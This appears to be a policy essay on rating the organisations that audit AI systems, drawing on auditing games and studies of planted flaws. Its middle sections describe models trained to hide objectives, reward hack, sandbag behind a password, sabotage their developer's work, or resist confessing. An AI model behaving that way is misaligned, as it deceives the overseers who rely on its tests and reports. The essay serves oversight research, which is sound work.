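An evaluator could detect 100% of deficiencies by reporting that every system is deficient, so the rater has to measure false alarms too. They matter most when real deficiencies are rare. If four of an evaluator's 20 clients are deficient and its detection rate is 90%, it will correctly report 3.6 of them on average. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it will also wrongly report 0.8 of the 16 sound clients, and about 82% of its warnings will be right. With a false alarm rate of 25%, it will wrongly report four, and more than half of its warnings will be wrong, which would soon give developers a good excuse for ignoring the evaluator.

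An alarming result can have an innocent explanation. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content on a set of difficult prompts, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. This was the company's own test, but an outside evaluator with the same scores and only a few days might well have reported that the model had got worse.

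Developers have an interest in calling findings false alarms, so they shouldn't make the final decision. The panel that judges whether findings are material could hear from the developer and the evaluator, then decide whether each flaw is real or leave the case open if the evidence is unclear.

Research on inspectors offers little help with false alarms. Ibanez and Toffel assumed that food inspectors never cite violations that aren't there, and their interviews with inspectors supported this. The assumption is reasonable for a freezer at the wrong temperature, but much less so for a judgement that a model would deceive its users. A longer list of violations isn't always a sign of skill either. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which inexperienced government inspectors tended to report everything, because they lacked the confidence to judge which violations were risky.

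False alarms also distort capture-recapture, and one evaluator's false alarms can lower the other's measured detection rate. If three of the flaws that only C reported don't exist, C has nine real findings instead of 12. D found six of those nine, so its detection rate is about 67%, not 50%. The panel should remove false alarms from both lists before the rater compares them.

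## Can evaluators be tested on AI systems with planted flaws?

The surest way for a rater to know how many flaws an evaluator could have found is to plant them itself. The rater builds some AI systems with known defects, mixes them with sound ones, and checks which ones the evaluator identifies as defective. AI researchers already run small-scale tests like this, called auditing games.

### How such a test works

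The rater, or a contractor it pays, first chooses a flaw that would be material in a real product, such as a coding assistant that quietly damages one customer's work. The contractor usually further trains an existing model on examples of the bad behaviour, which is much cheaper than building a model from scratch.

The contractor then has to confirm that the training worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 published test models. To pass, a model had to show its documented flaw on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The other six may have had weak versions of their flaws, but it would be harsh to mark an evaluator down for missing them.

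The rater then adds sound models, some of which should have harmless oddities so that an evaluator can't do well by reporting anything unusual. The rater gives all the models random names and gives every evaluator the same access and number of hours. It shouldn't reveal how many models are flawed, because an evaluator who knows that two of the five models are flawed can stop looking after finding two.

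The evaluator states how likely each model is to be flawed, describes any flaw it finds and gives the rater its evidence. The rater then calculates the evaluator's detection and false alarm rates, using rules written before the test. The rater controls access to the models, so the evaluator can't blame a low score on an unhelpful developer.

### Tests on people

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, seeking a high score in training instead of doing what people want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. One technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things it wouldn't say as an assistant. The exercise included no models without a planted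 flaw, so it tested whether teams could detect a flaw but not whether they would wrongly report one.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. At the UK AI Security Institute, one group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or performed below their ability on some tests. A secret password restored their full ability, so the group could prove that the flaw was real. Two of the other three models had harmless quirks, such as switching between languages while reasoning.

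A second group, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find which of the five models were sandbagging. To win outright, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for all three sound ones, with evidence that a referee found clear enough. It got one model right out of five. It was more than 90% sure that each of the sound models was sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was one of the two sandbagging models.

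The group then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It now caught the sandbagger it had missed, because training on a single correct answer sharply raised that model's scores. It also cleared one of the sound models. But it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so it finished with two right out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. Later analysis suggested that the group would probably have done better with time to retrain more models.

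An easier game at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade an audit, and added two sound versions. An AI agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who had two hours with the results identified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this only one time in 32. The agent's summary and scores had exposed just one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them.

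A rater should therefore test an evaluator's staff and software together, as a client would hire them. The Anthropic game did this realistically, using the company's pre-release audit settings and a researcher who does the same job in its real audits. But that researcher also co-wrote the paper, so the game is evidence about a developer's in-house audit, not about an outside evaluator.

### Tests on AI agents

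People can play each game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Recruiting enough experts for a large test is also close to impossible, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An AI agent can start afresh as often as the rater likes. Anthropic ran one on the model with the hidden objective, and it succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to pick them out of a lot of output. Anthropic had also used the hidden-objective game to develop the first agent, so the 13% and 42% figures may overstate its ability.

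Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four models to show each one, making 56 in total. They trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to stop it confessing when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

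With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals were less useful than the best of the other tools, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might use the tools better. More access doesn't automatically make an evaluator better at finding flaws, but a rater can measure whether it helps by running the same test with and without the extra access.

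The agent's success rate averaged 51% when flaws were planted using the easiest combination of training methods and 22% with the hardest. A rater could therefore more than double an evaluator's detection rate by changing how it plants flaws. The rate means little unless it is compared with another evaluator's rate on the same models.

AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all its models are flawed and it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows how common false alarms can be. The study used eight sound models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and 24 copies with planted flaws. A flawed copy might, for example, underestimate the risk to some group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited all 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It found the planted flaw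 in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models.

Those 21 runs should not all be counted as false alarms. Across all 32 models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, but most of the failed reports described something real that was too small to pass. About 15% of the checkable reports described something they couldn't find at all. A rater should therefore require evaluators to separate serious problems from trivial ones. GPT-6 Astra did this quite well on the flawed models, where it nearly always listed the planted flaw first, but on the sound models, the first problem it listed was often one that Liu and Yang couldn't find.

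These were small statistical models with 25 inputs, and the instructions listed the types of problem to look for. A simple program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI agent would audit a frontier model.

### How little a small test proves

Suppose one evaluator finds eight of ten planted flaws and another finds six. The usual way to show the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, and Wilson's formula for it works tolerably well with small numbers:

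(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of flaws found, n is the number of flaws, and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 49% to 94% for the first evaluator and from about 31% to 83% for the second. If both had a true detection rate of 70%, their scores out of ten would differ by two or more about 46% of the time. Published grades of "80%" and "60%" would therefore be little evidence that the first evaluator is better.

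The same formula applied to the experiments with sound models gives some very wide intervals.

| Test | Flawed models caught | 95% interval | Sound models wrongly flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without retraining | 1 of 2 | 9–91% | 3 of 3 | 44–100% |
| Taylor and colleagues, with retraining | 1 of 2 | 9–91% | 2 of 3 | 21–94% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher and agent | 3 of 3 | 44–100% | 0 of 2 | 0–66% |

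Taylor and colleagues say themselves that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team can't support any statistical guarantee.

To find out how many flawed models would separate an evaluator with a true detection rate of 80% from one with 60%, a rater can use a standard approximation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference between equally good evaluators to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each evaluator therefore needs 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 flawed models. About 40 would be enough if both evaluators examined the same models and the weaker one found no flaws that the stronger one missed. Distinguishing an evaluator that finds 90% of flaws from one that finds 30% takes only ten to fifteen models each. A small test can therefore identify a very bad evaluator but can't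 rank the good ones.

Repeating the test on the same models may not help. In the stroke study, the three runs on each flawed model always gave the same result for the planted flaw. Liu and Yang therefore treated their 72 runs as 24 when they calculated an interval of 80% to 99%.

Measuring a false alarm rate also takes many test cases. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, cites a company that tried its own checking software on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 6%.

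The group at the UK institute had 32 person-hours per model in its first round. At that pace, a test with 80 flawed models and 80 sound ones would take 5,120 hours, or about three years for one person. The Anthropic researcher needed at most 24 minutes per model, or 64 hours for 160, because an agent had already done the testing. Raters could run large tests that way, at least for flaws that nobody has tried hard to hide. For flaws that are harder to find, they will probably have to use a few models and give a rough grade, such as "no serious concern" or "missed most of what others found".

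### Do the scores carry over to real work?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the kind of extra training used to plant flaws changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, mainly in one direction. An evaluator with both the flawed model and the original can use this to isolate the planted flaw. A flaw that arose gradually in ordinary training might not produce such a concentrated change. Taylor and colleagues partly addressed this problem by forbidding the investigators to work out which original model each flawed model came from. They also thought that planted flaws could instead be harder to detect than ones that arise by accident.

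The best evidence on whether scores carry over comes from TrojAI, an American government programme that tested software for detecting "trojans", hidden behaviours that start when a particular trigger appears in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Government testers ran each research team's software on models the team had never seen.

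Software that did well on one kind of model often failed on another, and teams spent much of their effort tuning it to the current round. The testers also tried the software on models whose triggers worked less reliably than those in the official tests. On question-answering models from a 2023 round, it did nearly as well as before. On large language models from 2024, four programs with perfect official scores did worse, in the worst case about as well as guessing. So a high score is decent evidence about similar models with similar flaws, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

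Nobody appears to have compared evaluators' scores on planted flaws with the flaws those evaluators later found or missed for real clients. A rater that collects both could make this comparison within a few years. Until then, it can plant flaws in several different ways and see whether the same evaluators do well each time. It could also test evaluators on flaws that weren't planted, by asking developers for old model versions with serious defects that the developers fixed before release and never published.

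Natural flaws can also complicate scoring. Reese and colleagues found that clean models sometimes had natural weaknesses that looked like trojans, and false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. If an evaluator reports a flaw in a supposedly clean model, the rater should check whether it is real before counting it as a false alarm.

Evaluators may also try harder when they know they are being tested, as laboratories sometimes do with test samples. Their score then reflects their best work rather than their usual work. It is still useful, because an evaluator whose best people miss obvious flaws is unlikely to find them in routine work. Fixing the hours and requiring evaluators to use their regular staff would bring the results closer to their usual performance. With a developer's help, the rater could also submit a flawed model disguised as a normal job.

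Cost is a harder problem to solve. TrojAI's first image-recognition rounds had 1,200 to 1,600 models each, but its rounds for large language models had between 23 and 147 models, the largest of which had only about 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). AuditBench's main models have 70 billion, and planting flaws in them was fairly cheap because Sheshadri and colleagues trained only a small add-on to an existing model. A rater can also save money by testing several evaluators on the same set of models, provided that none of them reveals the flaws.

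Published test models stop being useful sooner, because the AI agents that evaluators use may have learned the answers in training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors add marker data to their private tests so they can later detect whether a developer has trained a model on those tests. Raters could mark their own test materials the same way.

### Planting errors in a company's records

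A rater can't use a flawed model to test whether an evaluator would notice a developer ignoring its own release policy. The rater could instead write the records of a fictional developer, including policies, test logs, minutes and incident reports, and plant errors in them. For example, the approval for a release might be dated two days after the release, or a worrying test result might appear in the logs but not in the report to the board. Other sets of records would contain only innocent slips, such as a misspelt name, to measure false alarms.

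*EnvOS* (2026), a system for checking tests of AI agents that operate computers, was tested in a similar way. A separate AI agent designed cases in which the evidence from a test was either corrupted or valid. The system accepted 12 of the 39 corrupted cases as clean and rejected three of the 16 valid ones. There were also 19 disputes over the correct verdict, so a rater should have two outsiders agree on the answer key before the test rather than let one person write it alone. The rater should also count "can't tell" separately from a wrong answer, as *EnvOS* does, because an evaluator that withholds a verdict hasn't accepted bad evidence.

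Fictional records are easier to examine than a real company, where much of the skill is knowing what to ask for. The rater can reproduce some of this difficulty by releasing each document only on request and by having someone play a manager who says the logs are in another department.

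## What is feedback from developers and academics worth?

Tests that use planted flaws and made-up records miss much of how an evaluator behaves on a real job, such as whether its staff lost a confidential file or misunderstood the developer's system. The people who worked alongside the evaluator know these things, but most of them have something to gain from what they tell a rater, so the rater has to separate each group's knowledge from its interests.

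### What a developer can report

A developer can usually tell whether an evaluator's staff were competent, kept its information secure and got the facts right. For example, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested the company's models for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources and copying themselves. ARC shared few details of its approach because it wanted to remain impartial, according to *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (Matsakis, 2023). After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the approach. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, and most of the people who know how to do it work for AI companies.

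This feedback was informative because it pointed to a specific weakness, elicitation, which another evaluator could check by repeating the tests with better prompts. It was also more believable than a complaint that ARC had been too harsh, because Anthropic was saying that ARC could have found more problems with Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic's remedy of more collaboration needs more caution, because a developer that knows the test in advance can prepare its model for it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need privacy too, for example to protect test questions that no model has seen. An evaluator could discuss its prompting methods with the developer and still keep the final tasks secret. A rater could reasonably lower ARC's rating for weak elicitation, if a second test confirmed it,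 but not for secrecy itself.

Anthropic also said that supporting ARC took full-time staff away from its own evaluations. That is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that ARC did poor work, since a thorough evaluator will probably ask for more help than a careless one.

Some developer feedback is easy to verify. Anthropic had trained its Claude models on a particular dialogue format, and Stanford University's HELM project tested them without it. The company said this gave a misleading impression of Claude's performance. Anyone with access to the models could check this by running the same questions with and without the format.

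### What everyone else can report

Academics can often judge whether a method supports a conclusion, but they seldom see confidential work. They may also compete with the evaluator, write papers with its staff, or receive grants from it or from the developer. A rater can require them to declare these ties, though excluding everyone who has one might leave no qualified reviewers. The rater can also show them the test design before the results, so they can't judge the method by whether they like the results.

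| Group | What it can see | What may bias it | A useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Competence, security, factual errors | Gains from leniency; resentment of a bad report | Which statement is false, and which record proves it? |
| Academics | Soundness of the method | Rivalry, joint work, grants | Would this test have found the flaw if it existed? |
| Deployers (companies that use the AI system) | What happened after launch | Having already relied on a clean report | What went wrong that the report should have covered? |
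| Insurers | Claims from many customers | Reasons to keep claims data private | Did systems this evaluator passed cause more claims than similar ones? |
| People the system affects | Harm in everyday use | Blaming the evaluator for a deployer's choice | What happened, and when? |

Deployers who commission an evaluation are less independent judges of it than they appear. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that in every job, the evaluator works with the client to define what "good" means for the system. A client that helped write the criteria will tend to find them sensible. Its feedback is more useful on how the system later performed with real customers.

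Insurers lose money when an evaluator misses an expensive flaw, so they have an unusually good reason to want accurate evaluations. But they can't contribute much yet. Fathom found that liability is still unclear when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, so insurers have little basis for pricing evaluators' cover. Claims will also arrive slowly and mostly concern ordinary business systems.

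People affected by an AI system can notice problems that no test of the model would reveal. Matsakis recounts an allegation that the insurer United Healthcare pressured staff to strictly follow an algorithm that determined when to cut off care for critically ill patients, although it was meant only as a guideline. If the allegation is true, the staff and patients were better placed to report this than anyone testing the algorithm's accuracy. A rater should pass such reports to the people who investigate missed deficiencies, because a patient can't be expected to know whether the evaluator was supposed to examine how staff used the algorithm.

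### Do satisfied clients identify good work?

The best evidence that clients can be satisfied with the wrong things comes from teaching. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigned students to teachers at random, so good students couldn't choose good teachers. Everyone in a course had the same syllabus and exams. In introductory calculus, the teachers also marked the exams together, each taking a different question, so a teacher could hardly raise their ratings by marking generously.

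Students then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics, science and engineering, so Carrell and West could measure each calculus teacher's effect on the same students' results in calculus and in the later courses. Teachers whose students did well in calculus tended to get better ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), but those whose students did well in the later courses tended to get worse ones (−0.31). The teacher who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best student ratings.

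Carrell and West can only speculate about why. Some teachers may have stuck closely to the exam, which they had seen in advance, while others taught a broader understanding that helped students later. The effects on learning were modest. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by about 5% of a standard deviation, whether in calculus or in the later courses.

A developer filling in a form at the end of an evaluation is in a similar position to those students. It knows whether the work was quick, polite and helpful for the coming release, but not yet what the evaluator missed. However, its engineers are experts on the system, whereas the students were still learning calculus, so developers should be better judges of technical competence. The study is a good reason to distrust satisfaction scores, but it can't show whether developers' favourite evaluators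 are worse than average. A rater could learn more by asking each developer again a year later, when some of the missed flaws will have been found.

### Retaliation

Feedback can also mislead because people fear retaliation. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers rated each other and could see a rating as soon as the other side left it. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Where both sides were unhappy, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

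This looks like retaliation, and it probably kept some unhappy buyers quiet. Two-thirds of users with any feedback had a perfect record, yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions.

One remedy is to hide each side's rating until both have submitted theirs. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, made this change in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings averaged 0.62 in the 15 months before the change and 0.21 in the 21 months after it. Programmers also received fewer ratings after the change.

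Bolton and colleagues tested the remedies with 192 students in a laboratory market, where sellers could secretly ship poor goods but buyers couldn't cheat. A seller's negative rating of a buyer could therefore only be retaliation. With open ratings, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Hiding the ratings raised those gains by 16%, which could have been chance, and reduced the share of buyers who left a rating from about 80% to 68%. In another group, the ratings stayed open, but buyers could add a rating that sellers couldn't answer. This raised the gains by a statistically significant 27%, with hardly any loss of feedback.

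Airbnb ran an experiment in which some hosts and guests saw reviews immediately, while others saw them only after both sides had submitted a review or two weeks had passed since checkout. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports that hiding reviews reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other side had written. Although the change made feedback more honest, it didn't measurably help customers avoid bad hosts or guests.

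Retaliation could be more or less likely in AI evaluation than in these markets. A buyer on eBay may never meet the seller again, while a developer and an evaluator may work together for years, and a developer can respond to a critical report by hiring another evaluator. But both sides employ professionals with reputations to protect. Nobody has measured retaliation between them. The online studies mainly support the simple precaution of collecting some feedback that the other side can't see or retaliate against.

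### Better questions and better records

A developer asked "How satisfied were you?" may reward leniency. A rater would learn more by asking whether the evaluator tested the version the developer supplied, whether anyone broke a security rule, and which factual mistakes remained in the final report. Each answer should come with a record the rater can check. The developer should answer the questions about conduct before it sees the evaluator's conclusions, so that a bad result can't affect its memory of how the evaluator's staff behaved. This won't always be possible, because evaluators often report dangerous flaws as soon as they find them.

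Disputes are useful evidence if the rater also records how they end. Suppose two evaluators each report 40 findings. One developer disputes 12 of the first evaluator's findings, and a panel decides that two were wrong. Another developer disputes three of the second evaluator's findings, and the panel decides that all three were wrong. Counting disputes alone would make the first evaluator look four times as bad, although it had fewer confirmed mistakes.

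Developers have little reason to report an evaluator's mistakes in their favour, so their feedback is likely to omit them. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a safeguard worked, for example, the developer may say nothing. The rater should therefore check a random sample of the favourable statements that nobody disputed.

A rating system should also keep disputes on file after the two sides settle them. eBay used to let traders withdraw negative ratings if both agreed. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) tested this kind of option in a laboratory and found that it made conflicts worse. Traders distorted their ratings for strategic reasons and became less trusting and less trustworthy. An AI developer could likewise threaten a formal complaint and offer to drop it if the evaluator softened a finding. Keeping every complaint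 on record with its outcome gives the developer less to offer.

The rater should publish each group's feedback separately. If developers give an evaluator 4.6 out of 5 and academics give it 2.8, readers who see only the average of 3.7 won't know that the two groups disagree. The evaluator might be pleasant to work with but methodologically weak, or the academics might not have seen its best work. The gap is worth investigating however much feedback counts toward the final grade.

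Developers' feedback is hard to keep confidential when an evaluator has few clients. If two developers have given an evaluator an average of 4.5, and a third response lowers the published average to 3.7, the evaluator can work out that the third developer gave it 2.1. The rater can make this harder by publishing once a year, in words instead of decimals, and only when several developers have responded. Specific accusations need different treatment, because an evaluator can't defend itself against a claim that it leaked a file unless it learns which file, and that will usually reveal who complained.

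Paying people for feedback, or pressing them for it, may not help. Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* describes another Airbnb experiment, in which reviews written in return for an incentive were more negative than ordinary ones but less closely related to quality. A rater shouldn't assume that harsher feedback is more accurate.

### Can a rater pay for honesty?

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction for cases where nobody knows the right answer. This method rewards a reviewer according to how well their report helps to predict another reviewer's report.

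Paying reviewers just for agreeing with each other doesn't work, because it can reward dishonest reviews. Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to be careful or careless, and an academic who reads its work will think it sound 85% of the time if the evaluator is careful and 45% of the time if it is careless. One reviewer reads the work and thinks it weak. The evaluator is now more likely to be careless, but there is still a 54% chance that a second reviewer will think the work sound. If the rater pays for agreement, the first reviewer therefore has a better chance of being paid by falsely calling the work sound.

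Under peer prediction, the rater instead turns the first reviewer's report into a forecast of the second's. If the first reports "weak", the rater forecasts a 54% chance that the second will report "sound". If the first reports "sound", the forecast is 71%. The first reviewer's score is then:

score = ln(the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report)

The score is always negative, and closer to zero is better. The reviewer who thinks the work weak can expect these scores:

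honest report: 0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = −0.69

false report: 0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = −0.75

A reviewer therefore earns more by being honest, as long as the second reviewer is honest too. (The numbers come from Miller and colleagues' example about product reviews.) The rater can add a constant to the payments so that no reviewer has to pay to take part.

But the reviewers can score much higher by colluding. If they all report "sound" without reading anything, each scores ln(0.71), or −0.34, while honest reviewers average about −0.63. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, note that the original method often has dishonest outcomes like this, in which reviewers score higher than they would by telling the truth.

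Some reviewers can gain by colluding even if others don't join them. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives a formula for how large the colluding group has to be. With the numbers above, and each reviewer scored against a randomly chosen colleague, two people are enough if there are fewer than 15 reviewers. Their gain would be tiny, but they would also avoid the work of reading. Few evaluators of frontier AI are likely to have 15 independent academics who know their work well, and those academics probably know each other.

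Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second reviewer at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert if the pattern of reports looks suspicious. They also suggest making the payments add up to zero, so that the reviewers can't all gain at once. But honest reviewers would then also average zero, and a group that always reports "sound" would still avoid the work of reading.

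Conflicts of interest are harder to overcome with developers. The rater can multiply the payments until an honest report pays more than a false one, but in this example the difference is only about 0.07 points. If a developer expected to gain $1 million from a false report, each point would have to be worth about $15 million. Even an honest report can be mistaken, and the Air Force students may well have believed their ratings.

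Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes one in which people told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) identifies another problem. Reviewers can coordinate without speaking by all basing their reviews on something irrelevant but easy to see, such as the length of an essay. Academics could likewise base their ratings on an evaluator's fame.

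Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. The rater has a trusted expert review a random sample of the same work, pays reviewers for agreeing with the expert on that sample, and pays a flat fee for the rest. They prove that this scheme gives reviewers a stronger reason to be honest, and needs fewer expert checks, than the peer-prediction methods they examined do when such checks are added. Reviewers have nothing to gain from coordinating, because their pay doesn't depend on each other's reports. A rater of AI evaluators could use the jobs it is already having a second evaluator re-perform for these checks. An academic who called a method sound would then earn more if the second evaluator, with the same access, found nothing seriously wrong with it.

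## How should several criteria become one published grade?

The evidence on the four criteria will often conflict. Suppose evaluator P scores 90 out of 100 for reasoning, 85 for methods, 40 for its record of finding material deficiencies and 95 for feedback, while evaluator Q scores 70, 75, 80 and 55 on the same criteria. P writes excellent reports and its clients like it, but it misses many material deficiencies. Which evaluator gets the better grade depends on how the rater combines the scores.

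| Rule | P | Q | Better grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 77.5 | 70 | P |
| Average with weights of 20, 30, 40 and 10% | 69 | 74 | Q |
| Average with equal weights, leaving out feedback | 71.7 | 75 | Q |
| Minimum of 50 on every criterion | Fails | Passes | Q |
| Profile with no total | 90, 85, 40, 95 | 70, 75, 80, 55 | Reader decides |

### What a weighted average assumes

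The weights in an average determine how many points on one criterion make up for a point lost on another. With equal weights, P's 40-point lead on feedback cancels Q's 40-point lead on record, so P ranks higher because of its scores on reasoning and methods. A rater who uses equal weights has decided, perhaps without noticing, that pleasing clients matters as much as catching flaws. With the other set of weights, one point for record counts as much as four points for feedback.

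The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings, says that weights are value judgements whatever method produces them, and that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters. If reasoning, methods and feedback keep equal weights, Q overtakes P once record counts for more than about 37% of the total. Choosing 38% rather than 36% for record would therefore put Q first, and that choice would be hard to defend.

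A rater can set weights without noticing. The rubric for reasoning suggested earlier has eight items, while an evaluator's record might consist of two numbers, its detection rate and its false alarm rate. Averaging all ten would give reasoning four times the weight of the record. Raters may also be tempted to give more weight to whatever has the best data, which here would favour published reports over missed flaws.

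Rescaling scores can reverse the ranking of two evaluators when a third joins. A common method gives the worst performer on each criterion 0 and the best 100. If P and Q are the only evaluators, P averages 75 and Q averages 25. When a weak evaluator, R, joins with raw scores of 20, 25, 60 and 15, it becomes the worst performer on three criteria. This raises Q's rescaled scores on all three, so Q now leads P by 76 to 75, although neither evaluator's performance has changed. A rater can avoid this by scoring each evaluator against a fixed standard.

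### Minimums and profiles

Setting a minimum for every criterion reflects a different judgement, that strengths elsewhere can't make up for a score below the minimum. This is plausible for record, since a well-argued report is little use if the evaluator missed the flaw. It is less plausible for feedback, because developers could then fail a strict evaluator by giving it bad reviews. If the minimum were 60 instead of 50, Q would fail too, only because of its feedback.

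With minimums, a competent evaluator can also fail through bad luck. Suppose the record score is the share of ten planted flaws that an evaluator finds. An evaluator that finds 60% of such flaws on average would score below 50 about 17% of the time. If a competent evaluator had an independent 10% chance of failing each of four criteria by bad luck, it would fail at least one about 34% of the time.

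American hospital ratings show how much the design of a minimum standard matters. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) combine five groups of measures into a rating of one to five stars. Some hospitals got five stars despite being in the lowest quarter for safety, according to slides from the Quality Reporting Center (2026). CMS (2025) responded by barring hospitals in that quarter from getting five stars, and plans to take a star off their ratings in later years. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that on 2024 data the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the deduction would have lowered 459. A "lowest quarter" rule would work badly for AI evaluators, because if only four were rated, one would always be in the lowest quarter, however good they all were.

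A profile lets readers weigh the criteria themselves. The US government refused a request to add an overall rating to its contractor reviews, explaining that the importance of quality, schedule, cost and other factors differs from contract to contract (*Federal Acquisition Regulation; Enhancements to Past Performance Evaluation Systems*, Federal Register, 2015). Users of AI evaluations also have different priorities. An insurer that covers hacking losses may care mostly about P's record, while a regulator that has to defend a decision in court also needs clear reasoning.

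A total score also doesn't show what needs fixing. In a technology index that the OECD uses as an example, Finland and Japan had similar totals, 74 and 70, but Finland scored 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scored 100 and 21. Adan and colleagues make a similar point about evaluators' working conditions. An evaluator that designs its own tests but can't afford to run them needs different help from one that only runs other people's tests, so calling both "under-resourced" wouldn't show what either one needs.

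But a profile still involves value judgements, because the rater chooses the criteria. A busy buyer may also see three high scores out of four and hire P. The best compromise is probably a profile with a minimum for record and pass-or-fail tests for independence, security and honesty about limits. Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, similarly no longer gives schools an overall grade. It grades several areas on a five-band scale and reports separately whether the school has met its duty to keep children safe.

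If a law requires a single grade, the rater should publish the weights and check whether other reasonable weights would change the result. If each criterion could count for 10% to 40% of the grade, P could finish between six points behind Q and 21 points ahead. The rater should then put P and Q in the same overall band, or say that their order depends on the reader's priorities.

### Why use broad bands?

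When evaluators have done few assessments, luck is less likely to change a broad band than a precise score. An evaluator that finds 70% of planted flaws on average has only about a 19% chance of getting the same score on two tests of ten flaws each. With three bands (0–4, 5–8 and 9–10 flaws found), it has about a 67% chance of landing in the same band both times.

Broad bands hide real differences, since an evaluator that finds five flaws gets the same grade as one that finds eight. The rater can partly fix this by printing the counts under the grade. It should also set the boundaries in advance. The OECD warns that percentile bands impose differences on the data even when the scores hardly vary. With five evaluators and five such bands, one would come bottom even if all were excellent.

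Three bands are probably enough for now, such as "serious concerns", "sound" and "strong", with a separate label for "not enough evidence".

### Separate grades for separate kinds of work

An evaluator that is good at biosecurity testing may employ several virologists but nobody who has audited a company's records, so it needs a separate grade for each kind of work.

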